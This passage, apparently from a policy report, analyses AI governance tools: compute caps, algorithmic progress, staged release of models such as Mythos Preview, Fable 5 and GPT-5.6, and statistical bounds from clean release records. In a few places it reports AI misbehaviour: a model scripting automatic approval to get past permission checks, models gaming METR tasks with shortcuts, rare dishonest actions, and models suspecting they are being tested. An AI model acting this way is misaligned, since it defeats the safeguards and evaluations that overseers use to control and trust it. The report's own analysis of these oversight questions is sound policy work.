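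Outsiders can estimate the total compute used in training from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, 10,000 of these chips would need about 12 weeks to train the 100-billion-weight model. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can check the customer's figure without seeing the model's design or data.

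### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider training compute the best measure available for deciding which models a regulator should examine. It is a single number that people can estimate in advance and outsiders can check. A developer might adjust a model to score badly on a particular test, but cannot easily cut the compute without making the model less capable. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, because the cost of training rises with compute. They estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and a run of 10^26 cost about $70 million.

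However, Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute only as a first filter. Compute correlates imperfectly with a model's error in predicting text, as does that error with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Under their proposal, crossing a compute threshold would therefore trigger notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results would determine most of the protective measures. They make an exception for a few precautions, such as strong cybersecurity during a large training run, which the developer could drop later if they proved unnecessary.

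The laws mostly follow this approach. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The model with 100 billion weights would fall just short of this threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, but would cross it with 17 trillion.

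A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act now use the same figure. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill whose requirements closely follow those two laws and a similar one from Illinois. Under any of the laws in force, a developer that meets its duties can train a model of any size.

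### Proposals for a real cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A more recent proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission.

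The ban would set a limit on new models that some existing models already exceed. Training DeepSeek's R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using current models, but nobody could train a new one with that much compute.

Enforcement relies on controlling the chips, because a leading model requires thousands of expensive, specialized ones. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. They would need continuing physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the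 chips might later reduce the number of inspections. The coalition could sanction countries that refused to cooperate and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s perform about 6 × 10^15 operations a second. They could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks but would need about five years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore complete a training run that should have been monitored, but would have great difficulty completing a banned one.

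Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be much worse than setting it too low. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI and that it lacks political support today. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

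The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, suggests a much higher cap in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He would limit training to 10^27 FLOP and running a model to 10^20 operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed. Security features built into the chips would help enforce both limits. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. It combines national licensing with an international treaty, and compute limits are one of its main tools.

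### Why a fixed cap loosens

Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. They improve the network's design, the training procedure and the data. Suppose these improvements divide the compute needed for a given capability by g each year. After t years, a developer who stays under a cap of C can train a model that would originally have taken

C × g^t

Researchers call training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress effective compute, and equal amounts of it mean roughly equal capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP will allow, after three years, roughly the capability that now takes 27 times as much compute, or 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

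Many estimates of g are close to 3. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a survey of the evidence, found that most estimates at a fixed level of performance were between 2.5 and 3.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study with a range of 2 to 6. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 indirectly, by tracking what people pay to run open models that reach a given score and dividing out the falling price of hardware. This method measures the efficiency of running models, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them.

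Other methods give much higher estimates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for pairs of models in which the later one matched the earlier one's capabilities with less compute. The yearly reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, though the paper calls this method "quite unreliable". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute and estimates a 60-fold yearly reduction, partly by assigning subjective weights to the levels. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that g is at least several-fold and possibly ten or more, but warns that changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

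| Yearly improvement, g | Where the figure comes from | What a cap of 10^25 FLOP allows after three years | Time for the cap to loosen tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *The Price of Progress* | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | Top of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.2 × 10^27 | 1.3 years |
| 10 | Median of the direct comparisons in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.0 × 10^28 | 1 year |
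| 60 | MIRI | 2.2 × 10^30 | 7 months |

The highest figure probably overstates how fast a worldwide cap would become less effective. A developer catching up with the leaders can copy their published methods and train on their models' answers. If everyone had to stay under the same cap, there would be fewer leaders to copy.

A cap might also slow improvements in methods. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over ten years, but for runs of 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20-fold. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which a new design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient.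 Forethought infers in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that past gains would have looked far smaller if compute had not been growing. Under a cap, developers would lose the gains that depend on growing compute. They could still improve their data, which Epoch AI suspects accounts for most of the recent progress.

AI is itself a reason to expect training methods to improve faster. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. If methods improved at double their old pace, a yearly gain of 3 would become 9 (3 × 3), and after three years a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow the equivalent of 7.3 × 10^27 FLOP. METR's estimate is for a single company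 and covers all kinds of progress, so it can't simply replace g. But a cap on new models doesn't stop developers from using existing ones to improve their methods.

Even a cap that loosens over time slows progress considerably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. With g at 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. A capped developer would therefore need about two and a half years to gain as much effective compute as an uncapped developer gains in one.

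Regulators could keep capabilities level by dividing the cap by g each year. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would then fall to 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. At the prices Heim and Koessler give, a run of that size cost about $260,000 in 2024, and it would cost less than $100,000 after three more years of falling chip prices. The regulator would have to watch far more people each year and could no longer rely on cost to keep most of them from doing dangerous runs. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. That restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips, and they propose using interviews and whistleblowers to check it.

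### Shifting compute out of the training run

A cap on training does not limit how much a model computes when somebody uses it. The model can write out long reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) found that programs given ten times as much training computation needed only about one-fifteenth as much computation during play to play the board game Hex equally well. A developer at the cap could use about 15 times more computation on each use to get the effect of ten times more training.

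For language models, extra computation at the time of use can similarly substitute for training compute on some tasks. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that it could let a model beat one 14 times larger on math problems that the smaller model sometimes solved anyway. On the hardest problems, more pretraining worked better. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. At the top of that range, a model pretrained with 10^25 FLOP would perform like an unimproved one pretrained with 2 × 10^26.

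Extra computation during use costs money every time, so a cap on training compute still makes the strongest abilities expensive to offer to millions of customers. The cap protects less against someone who needs to succeed only once, such as a hacker looking for one exploitable flaw. Aguirre's second limit, on operations per second, is meant to restrict computation during use as well.

A cap on training compute needs to specify whether it covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that thresholds count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent more compute and was hard to track. That was reasonable for a first filter at the time, but developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pretraining.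 If a cap excluded reinforcement learning, developers could shift compute to that stage. California's law counts training after pretraining toward its threshold, and the preamble to the EU's AI Act also calls for including it.

A model can still get a lot of practice when only a small part of its compute cap remains. Suppose the 100-billion-weight model has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP of a 10^25 cap. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes about six, so each token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. The remaining 10^24 FLOP is enough for 1.25 trillion tokens, or 125 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

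Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, so that it benefits from computation that isn't counted in its own total. When a cap first takes effect, models trained above it will already exist, and developers could use them as teachers for years. A rule could count the teacher's compute or forbid the practice. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on material from their own customers. Inspectors would find compliance harder to check than the number of chips, because a text file carries no reliable record of who or what wrote it.

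### A poor predictor can still give a bound

Critics object that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler discuss a 2024 paper in which Hooker questions whether compute tracks risk and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that the measure is crude. A large model may be harmless, and a small one trained on data about viruses may be dangerous.

A defender of caps can reply that a cap works as long as even the most capable model anyone can train within it stays below a dangerous level. Two models trained with 10^25 FLOP may differ greatly, perhaps because one learned from much better data, but a regulator only needs an upper bound on what any model trained with that much compute could do. This is easier to estimate than the abilities of a particular model.

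Zhang and colleagues fitted bounds of this kind. Most of them held for newer models, but the one for competition math did not, so the results only partly support the reply. A bound on capability therefore needs a margin to allow for better methods, and that margin has to grow the longer the cap stays in place.

A cap on training compute can work only for general-purpose models. A specialized biology model can be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot needs, so a cap strict enough to prevent it would also ban nearly all large language models. Regulators would have to control specialized models by other means, such as restricting their training data.

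### Limits on pace

A limit can apply to the speed of development instead of the size of a model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for slowing down enough to build AI safely but considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

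Anthropic took this precaution before the model existed. It could not yet test the model, but it could see that its security was not yet good enough to protect the weights of a more capable one. It based the decision on a general expectation that the model would be more capable, without predicting its specific skills.

The delay doesn't limit the model's size, and it probably has little effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would push these capabilities back by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues during the six weeks, so it can start the postponed run with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American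 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a delay may erase a good part of one company's lead and still hardly change when the technology arrives. The estimate also doesn't measure what Anthropic gains if it uses the time to secure the weights.

A limit on research compute would have a larger effect, according to forecasters from the same group. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use no more than 15 percent of their compute to make models more capable. The rest would go to serving customers and to other work such as safety research. The company in their example now uses 64 percent to make models more capable. They estimate that starting the limit in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

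Under their plan, a company would record every job its chips run, including the chip-hours and purpose, and an independent auditor would check the records. The auditor would also have to judge which research counts as making models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests avoiding some of these judgments by reserving a share of compute for safety work and requiring companies to publish the results. A company that secretly used that share for capability research would then be giving the results to its competitors.

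Congress is also considering limits on pace. On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. A fuller draft followed in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and if g is 3, methods alone would improve more than fivefold in that time.

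A company can plan its next training run to comply with the draft's limit on inputs, such as compute. It can confirm that it has kept to the draft's limit on capability growth only after training and testing the model, when it may already have exceeded the limit. To plan ahead, it would have to convert the capability limit into compute using an estimate of g. If the rule allowed effective compute to triple each year and methods alone tripled it, the company could not increase its actual compute at all.

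### What a cap takes for granted

A cap has to be in force before training begins, and a developer can calculate whether a planned run will comply. A regulator can apply it afterward only by ordering the developer to delete the model, which would not recover leaked copies.

The rule caps the number of operations used in training, so it can be written without specifying any behavior, capability or hazard. It would have limited Mythos Preview's hacking skill in the same way as any other skill, whether or not anyone had expected the model to be good at hacking. Whoever writes the rule still has to define which computation counts, including reinforcement learning and perhaps the training of a teacher model.

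A cap on training compute applies before the model can act, so a more capable model does not outwit it as it might a sandbox. But the cap limits capability less as training methods improve, and capable models can speed up that improvement. They can also be used to teach models trained within the cap.

Choosing the number is the part of a cap that requires the most foresight. A regulator has to forecast the most that anyone could achieve with a given amount of compute, using methods that may not exist yet, though not whether a model will deceive people or which skills it will learn first. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP and Aguirre's of 10^27 differ by a factor of a thousand. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year, they would make up that difference in a little over six years. If the factor is 60, they would do so in about 20 months.

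## Staged release and restricted access

After training a model, a developer can release it in stages, first to a small group and then to larger ones. This suits a model whose behavior nobody can predict, because the developer can see what happens at each stage before letting more people use it.

### What a developer can withdraw

Most developers first deploy a model internally. They may then give access to outside organizations that they have vetted and that accept limits on how they use it. After that, the public can use the model as a paid service, which the developer monitors while keeping the weights private. Some developers also publish the weights.

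| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff and systems | All access |
| Vetted partners | Selected organizations | All access, or one partner's |
| Monitored paid service | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms | All access, one customer's, or help with one subject |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with enough chips | Nothing |

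A developer can reverse any stage of a release except publishing the weights, but if someone steals the weights at any point, the developer can no longer control access to the model. Closing a customer's account also doesn't take back what the customer has already obtained, such as a working exploit.

### GPT-2 and structured access

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the company announced the model in February but withheld the full version, partly because people might use it to write convincing fake news. It then released larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November. The feared harms had not appeared by then, perhaps partly because alternatives had become available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staging was useful, since others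 could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent.

OpenAI published the weights of each version of GPT-2, so it could have stopped the release partway but could not have recalled a version already published. With GPT-3, in 2020, it kept the weights private and let customers use the model through an online interface. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this approach "structured access" in 2022. The developer limits what people can do with a model and prevents them from removing the limits by modifying or copying it. It can then widen access by adding users or permitted uses, instead of releasing a larger model each time.

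For several years, companies mostly used staged release and restricted access to test a model and add safety measures before selling it to everyone. The Decoder describes gradual release as an idea that didn't catch on.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic revived the idea on April 7, 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use so the partners could find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

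Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos notes that the company's policy on catastrophic risks did not require it to restrict access to the model. Anthropic decided to do so after seeing how well the model could attack software. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who leads the company's team for testing such dangers, says that feedback from an even smaller group of early users led to the restricted launch. A policy that restricted release only when a model crossed a listed threshold would have allowed Anthropic to release Mythos without restriction.

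Willison, an independent software developer, quotes Anthropic as saying that before a wider release it would need to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try these safeguards on a less capable model.

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its existing partners. They are the same underlying model with different filters. In Fable 5, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by distillation, and the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers them instead. The public therefore got most of the model's abilities, but not much of its help in the areas that had worried Anthropic.

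The case for this release rested mainly on tests of the filters. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tasks with its filters on, although nobody in that test was trying to evade them. Outsiders then spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters on a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK's AISI made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from these models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests.

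Anthropic set the filters to block too much rather than too little. Its head of product management told Nolan (2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*) that the company was releasing the model then because it had more confidence in its guardrails, and that they would block some harmless requests at first. Nolan also points out that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. That timing is a reason to want evidence that outsiders can check, though it doesn't show that money drove the decision to release then.

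Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company understood the concern to be a jailbreak, but that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic announced on June 30 that Fable 5 would return for everyone.

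Whether or not the order was justified, Anthropic could carry it out only because it had not published the weights.

In September, Anthropic loosened its restrictions to let users of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, but continued to block riskier requests. In November, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

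### OpenAI's vetted users and GPT-5.6

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program also gives vetted users less restricted versions of its models. Claw Times reports that the most permissive level in spring 2026 was GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders who need to test in a controlled environment whether a flaw is exploitable. Even this version blocked requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems. From June, individual users at that level had to use a phishing-resistant login method, because a criminal who takes over a vetted account gets its owner's access.

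At the US government's request, OpenAI added a stage to the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, opening it on June 26 to about 20 organizations that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but not to face limits this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

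OpenAI's tests placed GPT-5.6 below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The model found flaws in two browsers, along with components of an exploit, but did not build a complete exploit by itself. OpenAI still released it in phases, as a precaution against hazards the tests might have missed. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI also wanted to learn whether its filters got in the way of legitimate work.

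The model went on general release thirteen days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had done more testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official denied that any permission was required or granted. OpenAI said that companies and the government were acting before anyone had finished concrete standards for such releases.

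There was little outside evidence about the model. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that METR tested how long a task the model could complete on its own but could not give a clean score, because the model so often found ways to the right answer without solving the problem. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours if it counted these shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

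### What a clean record can prove

A developer can calculate how much a trouble-free stage reveals. Suppose a certain harm occurs in a fraction p of uses, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that n uses pass without the harm is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean record falls to 5 percent:

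(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a harm does not occur in 100,000 uses, the developer can be 95 percent confident that it occurs in no more than 3 of every 100,000. The true rate may be zero, but it could also be high enough to cause 30,000 harms if the public then uses the model a billion times. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the developer would need 3 billion uses without the harm, far more than any small group will provide.

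The same formula supports widening access gradually. If n uses have caused no harm and the next stage has m uses, the expected number of harms in that stage is at most about 3m/n, at the same level of confidence. A developer who goes straight from 100,000 uses to a billion risks up to about 30,000 harms. One who makes each stage ten times larger than the last risks up to about 30 per stage, and can stop after the first few harms if someone notices them. How much 30 harms matter depends on their severity, which could range from rude answers to attacks on hospitals.

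Some bad behavior is so rare that a release stage must be very large to be likely to reveal it. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos Preview, it found clearly dishonest actions by earlier versions in fewer than 2 in a million responses. At a rate of 2 in a million, testers would need about 1.5 million responses for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

The calculation also assumes that people notice a harm soon after it happens. A customer might use a model to find a flaw in June and exploit it in December, and a developer who ended the stage in July would have counted that use as harmless.

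A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal calculations during its main set of behavior tests and found signs in about 29 percent of the transcripts that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Real work for partners is harder to mistake for a test, so an early stage can reveal behavior that tests miss. But a model that deliberately waited for wider access or weaker monitoring would behave differently in the next stage, and its clean record would not help predict that change.

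Early users may differ from later ones. Developers choose vetted partners because they are unlikely to commit crimes, so their good conduct is little evidence of what criminals would do. Developers instead pay people to attack the filters, as Anthropic did. If testers find no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, and this is treated like zero harms in 1,000 uses, the upper bound is 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, members of the public who spent 100,000 hours attacking the filters could find up to 300. This estimate is rough, because attackers learn from one another and may be more or less skilled than the testers. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak.

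### A head start for defenders

While access is restricted, defenders can prepare for when attackers have the same ability. With Mythos Preview, they could find and repair flaws in widely used software. Willison considered the wait reasonable because it would give trusted teams extra time.

The head start ends when someone else offers a comparable model without the same restrictions. In April, Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in 6 to 18 months. Less than three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 73.5 percent on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 seems to have been weaker at complete attacks, and OpenAI restricted it too, so attackers did not gain unrestricted use of that ability in June. But if OpenAI had released it without restrictions, Anthropic could not have maintained the head start alone.

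Open-weight models set a firmer limit on restricted access, since users can remove any filters. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on general benchmarks. In cybersecurity the gap was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If the cybersecurity figure applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between early October and early November. But this lag is an average over many tests, and a model that few people can use may be harder to imitate. StanislavKrym reports that Amodei believes leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which include the best open-weight ones.

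By this reckoning, the nine weeks before Fable 5's release were only part of the defenders' head start. The filters on Fable 5 could extend it until they failed or an open-weight model caught up. Withholding the model from the public for two years would have given defenders little more time, at least against attackers who can run an open-weight model.

Defenders also need time to use what they find, because software makers have to write a fix and customers have to install it. Once a flaw is announced, attackers know where to look. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A hospital that installs updates once a month could be exposed for weeks. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI calls the present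 a "defender's window", which it expects to be brief, and it wants governments to help pay for and speed up this work. A head start helps less against dangers that nobody can counter so quickly, such as a new pathogen.

### Models at work before release

Rules about release usually concern customers, but a model can do a great deal before customers have access to it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the public announcement. Staff may give a model access to the company's code and research when it may still lack the filters and training that the developer adds before selling it. A rule that takes effect at release cannot prevent harm that occurs inside the company before then.

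Anthropic held a 24-hour review before staff could widely use Mythos Preview as an agent, which it had not done with earlier models. A small group ran about a dozen kinds of checks, including replaying a week of real coding requests from staff and testing whether the model would try to steal its own weights. The group found no evidence that the model had consistent harmful goals, and research leaders approved internal use.

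Anthropic says that this review missed the most concerning behaviors because they were rare, the tests did not include enough long tasks, and the small group could not try as many kinds of work as the whole staff. Anthropic discovered these behaviors later by monitoring staff use. In one case found this way, software refused to let an earlier version of the model start a second agent without permission checks. The model started one with the checks on, then wrote a script that pressed the approval key automatically.

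OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared during limited staff use of a model trained for long tasks, and that its existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It could do this without disrupting customers because few people were using the model.

Both companies have since made the step into internal use more formal. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. Anthropic, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes AI more capable. The wait applies to every such model, so nobody has to detect a danger first. If the company uses the two weeks for testing, it will get far more evidence than it could in 24 hours, but still not enough to find a behavior that appears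 after months or only in very large numbers of uses. Both companies' rules are voluntary, and each company can change its own.

### Objections to restricted access

Limiting access to a model also keeps it from people with good uses for it. OpenAI objected to the government's process for GPT-5.6 because it kept the best tools from companies, cyber defenders and foreign partners who needed them. The partners for Mythos Preview were mostly large American companies, which already had some of the best security teams. One reply is that these organizations maintain software that almost everyone uses, so a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation also protects a small firm in Kenya. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. But those repairs don't help an organization with its own specialized software, which no partner will examine. A program with published criteria that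 anyone can apply to would be fairer than a list of invited partners, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved in that direction.

Restricted access also gives power to whoever decides who gets access. A government could use that power to reward friends, and a company could use it to hold back competitors. OpenAI did not name the 20 or so organizations that received GPT-5.6 first, or say what kinds they were. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts Anthropic's right to filter requests about hacking and biology but calls its limits on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models "damaging". These limits may have a safety purpose, but they also affect people who compete with Anthropic. By June 11, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 included a revised account of the limits.

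Publishing the weights would spread the power more widely, but nobody could undo the release if the model proved dangerous. A better remedy is to limit how the people in charge can use the list. Anthropic opposed the June order but thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process that is set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a law could also require reasons for each refusal and an end date for each restriction.

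Outside researchers lose access too, including those who might discover what the developer missed. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe how developers restrict access for security reasons, leaving evaluators without the information they need. Their study, which drew on 39 experts and had Google's support, distinguishes researchers who can only send a model questions from those who can see some of its internal calculations or all of its weights and training data. Deeper access allows better tests but also means more could be stolen. They propose matching security measures to each kind of access instead of refusing access altogether.

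OpenAI began trying something similar in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. They work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules for settling disputes and publishing results. The groups can study more than a customer could, which answers part of the objection. But OpenAI chose them, and four groups cannot replace the thousands of researchers who can experiment freely with an open-weight model.

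### What a developer can schedule in advance

Before training, a developer can commit to a release schedule. It might allow two weeks of use by 50 employees, then two months with 40 partners, then a filtered public service, with no publication of weights for at least a year. The developer can also require a named person's written approval before each step. This commitment is easier to make before the model exists, when no customers are waiting for it.

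The schedule needs to name only groups of people, lengths of time and who decides, not a behavior, capability or hazard. But the choice of partners depends on what the model can do. Anthropic went to software companies because it had learned that Mythos Preview was good at hacking. If the model had turned out to be good at biology instead, Anthropic would have needed vaccine makers and public health agencies. Someone also has to name the subjects that the filters for a public release cover.

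Each expansion of access relies on evidence that the developer can gather only after training, so the unpredictability argument is right here that people have to build the model and test it. But the developer can decide before training not to expand access without that evidence, and can keep the first group of users small whatever the tests later find.

A developer can cut off a hosted model, weak or strong, provided that nobody has stolen the weights and the model has not escaped on its own. But the evidence from each stage becomes less reassuring as models improve. A stronger model may do more damage in a single use, so the same 3/n bound on the failure rate allows more harm, and it may be better at recognizing when people are watching. Internal deployment also becomes riskier, because the developer's own systems are the first that the model can harm.

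To set the size and length of the stages, a developer has to decide how many harms would be acceptable and how severe they could be, which requires a rough idea of the worst the model could do. It also has to estimate how soon others will offer the same ability. This forecast is about competitors rather than the model, but Graham's estimate of 6 to 18 months suggests that it can be wrong too.

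## How strict to make the safeguards without a forecast

Someone must choose a setting for each safeguard, such as the security level for the weights, the threshold of a data filter, or the length of a release stage. This choice seems to require a forecast of the model's abilities, which developers can't make. Biologists faced a similar difficulty in the 1970s, and engineers face it whenever they build something new.

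### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one species to DNA from another. They usually put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues warned in a published letter that nobody could completely predict the properties of the new molecules. They asked scientists to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria genes for toxins, until people could evaluate the hazards better or contain them.

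The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) gave their ignorance of the hazards as the reason for caution in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They concluded that most of the work could resume, but behind barriers, with the most protection at the beginning.

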